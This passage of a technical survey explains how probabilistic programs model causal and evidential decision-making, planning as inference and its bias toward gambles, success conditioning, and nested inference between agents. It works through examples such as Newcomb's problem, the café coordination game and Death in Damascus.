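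This surgery turns one diagram into another and is not part of either. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, make it part of the diagram by adding an intervention point with an extra wire, called a *grading wire*, that carries an instruction. If the instruction is "do nothing", the intervention point lets the value through. If it is a number p, the intervention point discards the value and outputs "yes" with probability p. The ordinary interventions are p = 1 and p = 0. A single diagram therefore represents the original model and all its interventions, much as an intervention point does in ChiRho.

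Grading also limits the intervention to the marked location. The original surgery replaces every copy of the chosen box, which could change the model in unintended places if the box occurs more than once.

Sarkis and Zanasi reprove a theorem from the 2019 paper about when observational data are enough to predict the effect of an intervention. In the smoking example, the data have to cover smoking, tar and cancer, and every combination of the three must have a positive probability. The hidden factor may remain unmeasured. If x and x′ range over smoking and not smoking, and t over the presence and absence of tar, their general formula becomes

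P(cancer | do(x)) = Σₜ P(t | x) · Σₓ′ P(x′) · P(cancer | x′, t).

To see how this works, suppose that half the population has a hidden lesion. Of the people with the lesion, 80 percent smoke, compared with 20 percent of the others. Tar forms in 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of nonsmokers. The probability of cancer is 0.1 without lesion or tar, the lesion adds 0.6, and tar adds 0.1. A statistician who cannot see the lesion would find these cancer rates:

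| | With tar | Without tar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Nonsmokers | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Half the population smokes, so the inner sum averages the two rows. It gives 0.50 with tar and 0.40 without. Weighting these by how often smoking produces tar gives

smoking: 0.9 · 0.50 + 0.1 · 0.40 = 0.49,
not smoking: 0.1 · 0.50 + 0.9 · 0.40 = 0.41.

An evidential agent that has observed none of this about itself treats smoking as raising the probability of cancer by 44 percentage points, while a causal agent treats it as raising the probability by 8. The statistician can find the causal figure without an experiment, but the method depends on the assumptions in the diagram, in particular that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that the hidden factor does not affect tar directly.

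*Towards an Equational Calculus of Interventions* (Agrawal, Bao and Holtzen, 2026) aims to make such derivations possible in a programming language by giving programmers equations for rewriting a model with hidden variables into one that no longer depends on them. Sarkis and Zanasi have proved that their own equations are sound, but completeness is an open question. Their interventions also apply only to yes-or-no variables.

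Conditioning inside a diagram has been harder, because rescaling one part generally does not combine well with the rest. In *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) draw a shaded box around the part that needs rescaling and add a rule for when one can remove the box. They use this calculus for both causal and counterfactual reasoning. Unlike the 2019 method, the calculus can compute the effect of an intervention without moving the model into a larger mathematical setting.

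Diagrams also show why counterfactuals need more than interventions do. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, prove that each type of interventional distribution in a causal graph corresponds to exactly one diagram in which no box occurs more than once. A twin program generally repeats a box. In Newcomb's problem, it uses the payoff box twice, once for the money the agent received and once for the money it would have received, and both uses take the contents of the same opaque box as input.

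## Programming an agent that chooses by inference

So far, the modeler has compared the acts by hand, running the program once for each act. A program can also make the comparison itself, which turns it into an agent. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) shows two ways to write such an agent in WebPPL, a probabilistic language based on JavaScript. In one, the agent passes the act to a model of the world as an argument. In the other, the model draws the act at random, and the agent infers which act goes with reaching its goal. The textbook presents these as alternative ways to solve the same simple problems, but they can lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem.

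### The act as an argument

In the notation used so far, the first kind of agent looks like this:

```
VALUE(a) = EXPECTATION(INFER(
             box    ← UNIFORM{full, empty}
             payoff ← PAY(box, a)
             RETURN(payoff)))

choice   = ARGMAX(VALUE, {one, both})
```

`INFER` runs a complete inference on the program inside it and returns the distribution of its results. The inner program receives `a` from outside instead of drawing a choice. This is equivalent to replacing the line for the choice with a constant, so the values are the causal ones, $500,000 and $501,000. An evidential agent needs an inner program that draws the choice from the common-cause model and then executes `OBSERVE(choice = a)`, but the last line stays the same.

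Evans and colleagues use the example of Tom, who is choosing a restaurant. A meal can be bad (utility −10), good (6) or spectacular (8). The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The expected utility is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so Tom chooses the French one.

People are less consistent than this, and the textbook's authors want to infer people's preferences from their choices. They therefore often replace the strict maximum with a *softmax*, which picks each act with a probability proportional to

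exp(β · VALUE(a)).

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the agent picks the best act more reliably. At β = 1, Tom chooses the French restaurant with probability 0.89. A softmax adds noise to the agent's choices but doesn't change which decision theory it follows. In the kitten problem with β = 1, an agent that applies a softmax to the causal values pets the kitten 73 percent of the time, while one that applies it to the evidential values does so less than 1 percent of the time.

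Some newer languages have a built-in statement for choosing. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes memo, a language for modeling how people reason about each other, with words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". The modeler can weight each act by exp(β · utility(a)) or ask for the act with the highest utility, according to the memo handbook reproduced in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026).

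*Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation* (Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen, 2025) presents dappl, a language with separate statements for random draws, choices, rewards and observations. In the paper's example, the chance of rain is 10 percent. Carrying an umbrella is worth 10 in the rain and −5 otherwise, while going without one is worth −100 in the rain and 0 otherwise. The language substitutes each possible policy into the program and computes its expected utility, which is −3.5 with the umbrella and −10 without. If the program first observes rain, the values become 10 and −100.

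The program has to average over the weather before it takes the maximum over acts. If it picked the better act separately for each kind of weather and then averaged, it would get 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 0 = 1, the value for someone who sees the weather before deciding. Cho and colleagues warn against this mistake because it is easy to make when a compiler evaluates a program from the inside out.

A choice in dappl has no probabilities, so a hidden state cannot influence it. But an observation after the choice can still introduce evidential reasoning, as in the constraint program.

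### The act as a random draw

The second kind of agent treats its choice as something to infer. Suppose Tom only wants pizza, which only the Italian restaurant serves. The program draws a restaurant at random, observes that Tom gets pizza, and returns the restaurant, which must be the Italian one. The usual name for this method is *planning as inference*. An agent that wants the million in Newcomb's problem could run:

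```
INFER(
  box    ← UNIFORM{full, empty}
  choice ← CASE box OF
             full  ↦ 0.99 one + 0.01 both
             empty ↦ 0.01 one + 0.99 both
  payoff ← PAY(box, choice)
  OBSERVE(payoff ≥ $1,000,000)
  RETURN(choice))
```

The result is "one" with probability 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each act is

P(a | goal) = P(a) · P(goal | a) / P(goal),

where P(goal | a) = Σₛ P(goal | s, a) · P(s | a).

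The last factor, P(s | a), is the one EDT uses, so one-boxing is again valued more highly because it is evidence of full boxes, even though it did not fill them.

This happens only because the program draws the choice from the contents of the box. Evans and colleagues instead draw the act uniformly, without reference to any hidden state. With `choice ← UNIFORM{one, both}` in the program above, the agent picks each act with probability 1/2, since neither affects its chance of getting the million. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states the general condition: conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same result if the agent also conditions on the full state and nothing unobserved affects both the act and the outcome. The source file of the 2018 textbook contains a hidden comment where it introduces planning as inference, "address evidential vs causal decision theory?", but the chapter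 doesn't discuss the question.

Even when it uses the common-cause model, planning as inference differs from EDT. It weights each act by P(a), the act's probability in the model, and so favors common acts, whereas EDT removes P(a) by rescaling. In Neal's example, where few people take one box, conditioning on getting the million gives one-boxing a probability of only 0.37.

The result also depends on the minimum payoff the modeler sets as the goal. If the goal in the program above is at least $1,000, the agent takes one box with probability 0.4975, because two-boxing guarantees that much. If the goal is at least $1,001,000, the agent always takes both boxes, because one-boxing can't yield that amount. EDT has no such threshold because it averages over all payoffs.

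The agent also chooses at random even when one act is clearly better. *Social cognition*, a chapter of the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, describes Sally, who wants a cookie from a vending machine. Button a produces a cookie 10 percent of the time and button b 90 percent of the time. Conditioning on a cookie makes Sally press b with probability 0.9, although always pressing b would be better. The chapter calls this "soft-max optimal", but the softmax is of the logarithm of the success probability, not of expected utility. If a cookie is worth 1 and β = 1, a softmax of expected utility gives b a probability of 0.69.

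Such an agent therefore has two distributions over its own act, one in its model of the world and one produced by the inference. In the Newcomb program, one-boxing has a probability of 0.5 in the first and 0.99 in the second. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) separates the two explicitly by adding two variables to a causal model, one for the agent's own model of the world and one for the decision theory it follows, which together determine the act. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion can then affect whether the agent smokes only by affecting what it believes or which theory it follows. The agent may still believe that lesions make people smoke.

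### Why weighting runs favors gambles

A goal is either reached or missed, but utilities come in degrees. To handle them, planning as inference uses a softer kind of observation. `FACTOR(x)` multiplies the weight of a run by exp(x), so runs with a high x count for more. There are two places to put it:

```
Average first:                  Weight each run:

act ← UNIFORM{sure, gamble}     act ← UNIFORM{sure, gamble}
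FACTOR(β · VALUE(act))          u   ← OUTCOME(act)
RETURN(act)                     FACTOR(β · u)
                                RETURN(act)
```

The program on the left computes the expected utility of the act in an inner inference and then applies the factor, so the weight of an act is exp(β · E[u]). The program on the right draws a single outcome and weights that run by exp(βu). When the inference adds up all runs with the same act, the weight of the act becomes

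Σᵤ P(u | a) · exp(βu) = E[exp(βu)].

The exponential function curves upward, so for β > 0 this average is larger than exp(β · E[u]) whenever the outcome is uncertain. The program on the right therefore gives risky acts a bonus. Suppose β = 1 and the agent can have a sure payoff of 1 or a 25 percent chance of 3:

| | Sure payoff of 1 | 25% chance of 3 | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.75 | |
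| exp(E[u]) | 2.72 | 2.12 | Sure payoff, probability 0.56 |
| E[exp(u)] | 2.72 | 5.77 | Gamble, probability 0.68 |

The second agent treats the gamble like a sure payoff of log 5.77 ≈ 1.75, more than twice its expected value. Weighting each run also reverses Tom's choice of restaurant. Evans and colleagues average first, so Tom chooses the French restaurant with probability 0.89. If they weighted each run instead, he would choose the Italian restaurant, which has many spectacular and terrible meals, with probability 0.62.

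Changing β does not solve the problem. The agent that weights runs prefers the sure payoff only if β is below about 0.26, where its choices are nearly random. At β = 0.1, it picks the sure payoff with probability 0.504. As β grows, the agent increasingly ranks acts by their best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

When payoffs are normally distributed and β = 1, the agent scores an act by its mean payoff plus a bonus of half the variance, as *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) derives for a single step. The agent therefore favors noisier payoffs when the means are equal. The paper replaces the exponential with an S-shaped logistic function, which keeps the bonus from growing without limit but still doesn't rank acts by expected utility in general.

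### What the repair holds fixed

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the optimism comes from. Each step has a yes-or-no variable O ("optimal"), which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this at or below 1.) The agent conditions on O being true and infers its act, but this also changes the probabilities of outcomes. In the gamble above, the chance of winning is 0.25, but it rises to 0.87 given that the agent gambled and O is true, so the agent chooses as if it had some control over whether it wins.

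Levine's remedy is to hold the world's probabilities fixed and let the inference change only the probabilities of the acts. Among all distributions of the form q(a) · P(e | a), the agent looks for the one closest to the distribution conditioned on O. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of the two distributions. Because P(e | a) appears in both, it cancels. If the acts are equally likely beforehand, what remains is to maximize

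Σₐ q(a) · E[r | a] − Σₐ q(a) · log q(a),

the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. The solution is q(a) proportional to exp(E[r | a]), which is the softmax of expected utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

With a hidden state, the modeler also has to decide which of its probabilities to hold fixed. Levine's basic model has no hidden cause of the act, so the question does not come up there. In the common-cause program for Newcomb's problem, holding the contents of the box at P(s) gives a softmax of the causal values, and holding them at P(s | a) gives a softmax of the evidential values. (Both results are exact here because the program treats the two acts symmetrically. In general, the prior probabilities of the acts add another term.)

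The choice between the decision theories is therefore separate from the choice of where to average. With the $1 and $10 boxes, a predictor that is 80 percent accurate and β = 1 per dollar, the four combinations give:

| | Average first | Weight each run |
|---|---|---|
| Act does not depend on the box | Both boxes, 0.73 | Both boxes, 0.73 |
| Act depends on the box | One box, 0.99 | One box, 0.60 |

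In the first row, it makes no difference where the average is taken, because two-boxing adds $1 whether the box is full or empty, which multiplies every weight by the same amount. In the second row, weighting runs brings the agent close to two-boxing, because the rare runs in which a two-boxer gets $11 have very large weights. This agent takes one box only if the predictor is right more than 73 percent of the time, while for EDT 55 percent is enough. The kitten problem has the same payoffs up to a constant, so the table also applies there, with petting in place of two-boxing.

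This repair, holding the dynamics fixed, can make policies too random, according to *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (2025). *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (2024) instead makes attitude to risk adjustable. It replaces the usual measure of distance with a family of measures, and a single parameter determines whether the agent seeks or avoids risk. This is useful for someone who wants a particular attitude to risk, but the utilities of an ordinary expected-utility agent already include its attitude to risk.

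### Conditioning on success

Machine learning uses a version of planning as inference on a large scale. A developer lets a system act, keeps the attempts that succeeded, and trains the system to imitate them. Language models, for example, learn from their own correct answers. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) asks what this procedure optimizes.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, the method does not favor gambles, but it can improve the policy very slowly. In Russo's example, one option succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the system initially picks each half the time. After conditioning on success, it picks the better option with probability 0.505. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, about 1 percent of the possible improvement. If the developer repeated the procedure, starting each round with the latest policy,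 the system would need about 230 rounds to reach the point of picking the better option 99 percent of the time.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. He also shows how to apply it to graded payoffs without making the agent favor gambles. The developer rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. An act's success rate then equals its expected rescaled payoff. In the earlier example, dividing by 3 gives the sure payoff a success rate of 1/3 and the gamble one of 1/4, so the agent picks the sure payoff with probability 4/7, or about 0.57.

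Developers more often call a run a success if its payoff exceeds a threshold, which can reintroduce the problem. With a threshold just below 1, the agent picks the sure payoff with probability 0.8. With a threshold of 2, it always gambles. Russo gives an example with 100 options, where 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1, and one reliably yields about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds help the agent find the reliable option faster than the faithful labels do, but very high thresholds make it prefer the volatile options, which lowers its average payoff.

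Russo's guarantee assumes that the system chooses based on a state that its imitator can also see. It does not extend to the kitten problem, where the parasite affects the choice but the imitator cannot see it. With utilities rescaled between 0 and 1, the success rate is 3/11 among agents that pet the kitten and 8/11 among those that do not. Agents that imitate the successful ones, without regard to their own infection, will therefore leave the kitten alone 8 times out of 11. Their average utility is −4.73, compared with −4.5 in the original population, because they give up some of the pleasure of petting and just as many of them are ill.

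### Treating the future as known

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, trace several errors in such programs to conditioning on a future event as though it were a present observation, and connect this to Newcomb's problem. In their main example, Alice wants to meet Bob. Each of them usually goes to the first of two bars with probability 0.55. A program that draws both locations and observes that they match sends Alice to the first bar with probability

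0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.60.

If she only wants to meet Bob, she should go there every time. The program effectively lets her know where Bob is in each run.

The link to Newcomb's problem is weaker than Tolpin and Dobkin suggest. Before the observation, Bob's location is independent of Alice's, so her choice is no evidence of where he is. Under both EDT and CDT, she should go to the first bar. Like Sally at the vending machine, she makes the mistake of choosing an act in proportion to how often it goes with success, instead of choosing the best act. The two theories would differ only if something like a shared habit influenced both Alice and Bob.

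Tolpin and Dobkin also criticize *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018), which simulates a chaser looking for a runner in a city. Seaman and colleagues weight each pair of imagined paths by the exponential of how long the chaser can see the runner. They explicitly distinguish this from first averaging the reward over many runner paths, which would require an inner average for every chaser path.

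To show the problem, Tolpin and Dobkin suppose that Alice now wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first bar with probability 0.55. She gets a reward of 1 for avoiding him and likes both bars equally. Her best policy is always to go to the second bar, for an expected reward of 0.55. According to Tolpin and Dobkin, the shortcut sends her there only 55 percent of the time and makes her expect a reward of 1, as if she could always pick the bar that Bob had not picked. She would actually avoid him about half the time. These figures hold for large β. At β = 1, both methods send her to the second bar about 52 percent of the time. As β grows, that share approaches 100 percent if rewards are averaged first, but it never exceeds 55 percent if runs are weighted.

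Their own solution is *stochastic conditioning*, in which the program observes a whole distribution instead of a single value. If q(y) is Alice's probability that Bob will be at bar y, her choice a gets the weight

P(a) · exp(Σ_y q(y) · log P(y | a)).

The average is now inside the exponential, as in the softmax of expected utility. P(y | a) expresses how much Alice wants to meet Bob, based on the probability m that she would go to his bar if she knew where he was and had no other preference. With m = 0.9, she goes to the first bar with probability 0.60, and this probability approaches 1 as m approaches 1. Tolpin and Dobkin do not regard the remaining randomness as an error. They argue that someone who eats eggs on some mornings and porridge on others would be less happy eating only the dish they slightly prefer.

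Stochastic conditioning removes the bonus for gambles but does not determine whether the agent follows EDT or CDT. Tolpin and Dobkin's general definition lets q depend on the agent's act, for games in which the other player sees that act before moving. In Newcomb's problem, a modeler could let q give the probability of a full box given the act, which would make the agent evidential, or make q independent of the act, which would make the agent causal.

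## Programming agents that predict other agents

When Alice wanted to meet Bob at a bar, her program gave him a fixed probability of being at each one. But Bob may be trying to meet Alice too, and may expect her to take that into account. A modeler can represent this by replacing the line that samples Bob's location with a complete inference about Bob's own program, which may contain an inference about Alice's. *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) uses this technique, called *nested inference*, to model how people think about each other. Stuhlmüller's thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* (2015), explains that nested inference requires a programming language because earlier formalisms could apply conditioning to a model but not represent it inside one, as a probabilistic program can.

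### Two people and two cafés

Stuhlmüller and Goodman's first example is a coordination game, which Zhang and Amin (2022), in *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*, write out with numbers. Alice and Bob want to meet in one of two cafés and cannot contact each other, but each knows the other's taste. Going by taste alone, Alice would pick Café A with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.45. With the levels numbered from 0, the program is:

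```
ALICE(d) = INFER(                BOB(d) = INFER(
  alice ← 0.8 A + 0.2 B            bob ← 0.45 A + 0.55 B
  bob   ← BOB(d)                   IF d > 0:
  OBSERVE(alice = bob)               alice ← ALICE(d − 1)
  RETURN(alice))                     OBSERVE(alice = bob)
                                   RETURN(bob))
```

The depth d keeps the recursion finite. At depth 0, the *base case*, Bob just follows his taste. Alice's runs then end with both at Café A with probability 0.8 · 0.45 = 0.36 and both at Café B with probability 0.2 · 0.55 = 0.11, so she picks A with probability 0.36 / 0.47 ≈ 0.77. At depth 1, Bob uses this result in his own inference, and Alice uses his result in hers.

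| Depth | Alice picks A | Bob picks A | They meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Each observation multiplies one person's odds by the other's. Alice's taste gives odds of 4 to 1 for Café A and Bob's gives 9 to 11, so her odds at depth d are

(4 · 9/11)^(d + 1).

The product in brackets is about 3.3, so the odds grow with every level and both end up at Café A. If Bob preferred Café B with probability 0.9, the product would be 4/9 and both would end up there, because his preference would be stronger than Alice's. If Bob's preference for B were as strong as Alice's for A, the product would be 1, and more levels of reasoning would not help them meet.

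The programmer Hakan Kjellerstrand translated a version of this game in which the players prefer one bar with probability 0.6. Alice goes to that bar in about 77 percent of the samples, which is what the same arithmetic gives for three such preferences multiplied together.

### Why the inner inference needs rescaling

`INFER` rescales the surviving runs to a total of 1 before the outer program uses them. Zhang and Amin show what this changes with a fair coin y and a second variable x that has to match it:

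```
y ← UNIFORM{true, false}         y ← UNIFORM{true, false}
x ← 0.2 true + 0.8 false         x ← INFER(
OBSERVE(x = y)                          x ← 0.2 true + 0.8 false
RETURN(y)                               OBSERVE(x = y)

RETURN(x))
                                 RETURN(y)
```

In the program on the left, y is true with probability 0.2, because x seldom matches y when y is true. In the program on the right, the probability remains 0.5, because the inner inference finds a matching x for either value of y, and how hard it is to find one does not affect y. Zhang and Amin prove that the inner inference is equivalent to a loop that redraws x until it matches y.

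In the Monty Hall problem, separate rescaling would discard evidence the player has seen. When Bob imagines Alice and rules out some of her options, there is no such evidence to discard, because nobody has observed anything about the world.

A teaching game from the textbook chapter *Inference about inference* shows what goes wrong without the rescaling. The chapter uses Church, an early probabilistic language based on Lisp. In the game, a teacher holds one of two three-sided dice and chooses one side to show a learner, who must guess which die it is. Die A lands on red, green and blue with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and die B with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In this example, the teacher shows green.

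At depth 0, the learner assumes that the teacher rolled the die, so die B has probability 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. At depth 1, the learner assumes that the teacher picks the side that would lead a depth-0 learner to the right die. With die B, she would often have shown red, which die A cannot produce. She therefore shows green with probability 0.41 with die A, but only 0.30 with die B.

| Depth | Probability of die B, teacher's inference rescaled | Not rescaled |
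|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Without rescaling, green keeps the weight it had at depth 0 and the learner's answer never changes, because the teacher's better option with die B affects the calculation only through the total that her inference divides by. In experiments the chapter reports, people made the deeper inference only when they believed that a helpful teacher had chosen the examples.

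Leaving out the inner rescaling makes no difference in the café game. Zhang and Amin prove that the program is equivalent to one in which Alice and Bob call each other's procedures without an `INFER` around the call. Alice cannot tell Bob what she has picked, so her inference about him is the same in all her runs, and the total it divides by cancels. Zhang and Amin found this surprising because the game was the standard first example of nested inference. The inner rescaling is needed when the inner program receives something that varies between runs, such as the teacher's die.

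### A predictor that reasons about the agent

Newcomb's predictor can also work by nested inference. Suppose that the boxes hold $1 and $10, and that the agent takes the act with the higher expected payoff given what it thinks the predictor will do:

```
PREDICT(d) = INFER(
  choice ← CASE d OF
             0    ↦ UNIFORM{one, both}
             else ↦ AGENT(d − 1)
  RETURN(choice))

AGENT(d) = ARGMAX(VALUE, {one, both})
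  where VALUE(a) = EXPECTATION(INFER(
          prediction ← PREDICT(d)
          RETURN(PAY(FILL(prediction), a))))
```

At depth 0 the predictor guesses, so one-boxing is worth $5 and two-boxing $6, and the agent takes both boxes. At depth 1 the predictor runs this agent and correctly predicts two-boxing. One-boxing is now worth $0 and two-boxing $1, so the agent again takes both boxes. The same happens at every greater depth. Even if the predictor always predicted one-boxing at depth 0, and so was always wrong there, its predictions would still always be correct from depth 1 on.

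One level is enough because this agent two-boxes whatever the prediction is. In "Death in Damascus", where the merchant wants to be wherever Death is not, the same pair of programs behaves quite differently:

| Depth | Newcomb's predictor | Agent | Accuracy | Death | Merchant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | guesses | both boxes | 50% | guesses | stays | 50% |
| 1 | "both" | both boxes | 100% | Damascus | flees | 0% |
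| 2 | "both" | both boxes | 100% | Aleppo | stays | 0% |
| 3 | "both" | both boxes | 100% | Damascus | flees | 0% |

Death runs the merchant's program at a depth one lower than the merchant uses, so Death always goes to the city the merchant would have chosen with one less step of reasoning. Increasing the depth does not help, because Death is sure to be right only by reasoning exactly one level deeper than the merchant thinks Death does, which means the merchant is wrong about Death's depth. The base case also affects the choices at every later depth. If Death went to Damascus at depth 0 instead of guessing, every later entry for Death and the merchant would switch cities.

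The Newcomb agent above is causal because `VALUE` receives the act as an argument, but an evidential agent would also take both boxes. From depth 1 on, it can work out that the prediction is "both", so its act provides no evidence about the prediction, even though the predictor is never wrong. In the simulation program, the two calls of `AGENT` returned the same act because they ran the same code on the same input. With a depth limit, their inputs are `d` and `d − 1`, so their outputs are no longer guaranteed to match.

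The act becomes evidence again if the agent is unsure about something that the predictor knows. Suppose there are two types of people, one of which takes one box 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The predictor knows the agent's type and draws its forecast from an inference about that type. An agent that does not know its own type should expect the forecast to match its choice with probability

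0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

EDT then values one-boxing at $6.80 and two-boxing at $4.20, while CDT values them at $5 and $6. If the predictor instead always forecast the type's more common choice, it would be right 80 percent of the time, like the familiar predictor.

This makes EDT's recommendation depend on depth as well. If people of both types follow the evidential advice, a predictor one level deeper forecasts one-boxing for all of them. An evidential agent that knows this is certain of getting the $10 and takes both boxes. At the next level, the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone, so the opaque box is empty and the agent again takes both. EDT recommends one-boxing only at the level where the predictor expects people to follow their inclinations.

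A modeler can avoid the mismatch in depths by ending the recursion at random, as *Inference about inference* does with a listener who sometimes takes a sentence literally. A predictor might guess with probability 0.1 and otherwise run `AGENT` itself, without passing it a depth. A causal agent still takes both boxes, and the predictor is right 95 percent of the time. In Damascus, this recursion has no solution, because Death is probably wherever the merchant chooses to be, so he should always make the other choice.

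### Recursion without a fixed depth

When a recursion ends at random, a computer cannot calculate its result by following every run to the end, since runs can be arbitrarily long. Sometimes it can solve an equation instead. Suppose Bob follows his taste with probability 1/2 in the café game and otherwise reasons about Alice. If x is the probability that she picks Café A, her odds have to satisfy

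x / (1 − x) = (36/11) · (1 + x) / (2 − x),

which gives x ≈ 0.84. Stuhlmüller's thesis describes an algorithm that translates programs with discrete variables into such systems of equations.

A nested program with unlimited recursion may not always have a well-defined meaning. Without nesting, one can first define what happens in a single run and then add up the weights of all runs. With nesting, these two definitions depend on each other, because the weight of a single run has to be divided by the total weight of every inner program it calls, and that total depends on all the runs of the inner program, including those that never end.

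Zhang and Amin break the circle by limiting the number of steps. A program with n steps left may use only totals that its inner programs reach within the remaining budget. For each n, they define two quantities:

- the weight of the runs that have returned a result within n steps,
- the weight of all runs that no observation has ruled out by then, finished or not.

Zhang and Amin prove that the first never falls and the second never rises as n grows, so both approach limits, which define the meaning of the program. For example, in the loop that redraws x until it matches a true y, each round succeeds with probability 0.2, so the finished weight is 0.89 after 10 rounds, 0.99 after 20, and 1 in the limit. The proof is difficult because the weight of a single run can rise or fall when the inner totals change. They checked the central parts with the proof assistant Coq.

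The theorem has two conditions that matter for programming agents. First, no observation may multiply a run's weight by more than 1, so a modeler who uses `FACTOR` with rewards has to shift them so that none is positive. Second, if an inner program's observations rule out all its runs, their total weight is zero, so the weights can't be normalized and the outer program stops with an error. This happens when an agent imagines another agent doing something impossible, and EDT has the same problem with acts of probability zero.

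Zhang and Amin's second main result is a method for proving that two programs are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one with the other inside any larger program would not change how the larger program behaves. The coin example shows why comparing the two programs' results in isolation is not enough. Given a fixed y, both versions of the line for x return a matching value, but only one affects the coin. One application of the method is proving the equivalence for the café game.

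The theorems do not cover the predictor program above, because Zhang and Amin's language has random draws, weights and nested inferences, but no operation that takes an exact average and then picks the best act. Their planning robots draw a future cost and weight the run by exp(−cost), so when outcomes are uncertain, they favor gambles in the same way as other agents that weight each run.

### What nesting costs

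Equivalent programs can take very different amounts of time to run. Zhang and Amin ran the café game in WebPPL with and without nested inference, which they prove equivalent, using exact enumeration. The running time grew exponentially with the depth without nesting, but only linearly with nesting. Alice needs the same inference about Bob whichever café she considers, and its result is a fixed distribution, so the nested program can compute it once, store it and reuse it.

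Where a modeler puts the inner inference also affects running time. Zhang and Amin compared two programs for an agent that plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. In one, the inner inference covers only the next act, and in the other it also covers the costs that follow. The programs are equivalent, but with 14 steps to plan, the first took about 100 times as long. Both became exponentially slower as the number of steps grew. The gap was similar in a game where two agents collect prizes and try to keep their distance from each other.

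Many models have too many possible runs to enumerate, so the computer has to draw samples. Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, found that existing languages handled nested inference in ways that gave inconsistent estimates, which may not approach the right answer even with unlimited samples. Rainforth distinguished several ways of nesting, stated what each needs to converge, and proposed a sampling method that makes these conditions easier to meet.

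The problem arises because an outer program usually does more with an inner average than add it up. Take the earlier gamble with a 25 percent chance of 3, to which an agent that averages first should give the weight exp(0.75) ≈ 2.12. If the inner inference estimates the average from M samples, the weight is, on average,

(0.75 + 0.25 · exp(3/M))^M.

| Inner samples M | Average weight of the gamble |
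|---|---|
| 1 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.14 |
| Exact | 2.12 |

Running the outer program more times reduces the noise but not this bias. With one inner sample, the agent in effect weights each run and prefers the gamble to a sure payoff of 1, which has a weight of 2.72. It needs at least four inner samples to prefer the sure payoff.

The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of inner samples per outer sample. With N outer samples, the squared error is therefore about a/N + b/M² for some constants a and b, and the program draws N · M samples in total. For a given total, the error is smallest when M grows like the square root of N. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for a program without nesting.

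Sampling error is a worse problem when the agent chooses the best act, because a tiny error can reverse the choice. At depth 0, the merchant in Damascus compares 500 for staying with 499 for fleeing. If he estimates Death's whereabouts from 100 samples, he wrongly flees 46 percent of the time. With a million samples, he still does so about 16 percent of the time. Each such mistake switches the cities at all greater depths, and the output doesn't show that sampling noise caused the switch.

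An early attempt to use nested sampling in a realistic setting was the pursuit game of Seaman and colleagues, on a map of the city of Bremen. The chaser sees only a 45-degree field that buildings can block, and does not know where the runner is. Three programs are nested inside one another:

1. The chaser imagines a path for itself and paths for the runner, and favors its own paths that keep the runner in view for long.
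2. The imagined runner travels between two of ten locations, knows where the chaser is now, and avoids being seen by an imagined chaser.
3. That imagined chaser simply heads for a random location.

At each step, the computer draws K paths for the chaser and, for each one, L paths for the runner. The chaser makes only the first move of its chosen path, then plans again. The runner program receives the chaser's past route but not the path the chaser is considering, so the runner program's total cancels for a given past, as in the café game. Seaman and colleagues found that both agents behaved sensibly with this scheme, and measured how dividing samples between the levels affects the variance of the estimates. A larger L reduces that variance but does not reduce the preference for gambles that comes from weighting runs.

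### A language for reasoning about minds

In a general-purpose language, the modeler has to put every `INFER` and every observation in the right place. The language memo, which Kartik Chandra, Tony Chen, Joshua Tenenbaum and Jonathan Ragan-Kelley presented in 2025, places them automatically. The modeler combines memo's keywords into statements of the form "Alice knows that Bob wants ...", with any number of agents and levels of nesting. For the café game, the modeler would write that Alice knows her own taste, thinks that Bob chooses in a certain way, and chooses accordingly. The finished model runs on graphics processors to save time. Several research groups now use memo to study social reasoning.

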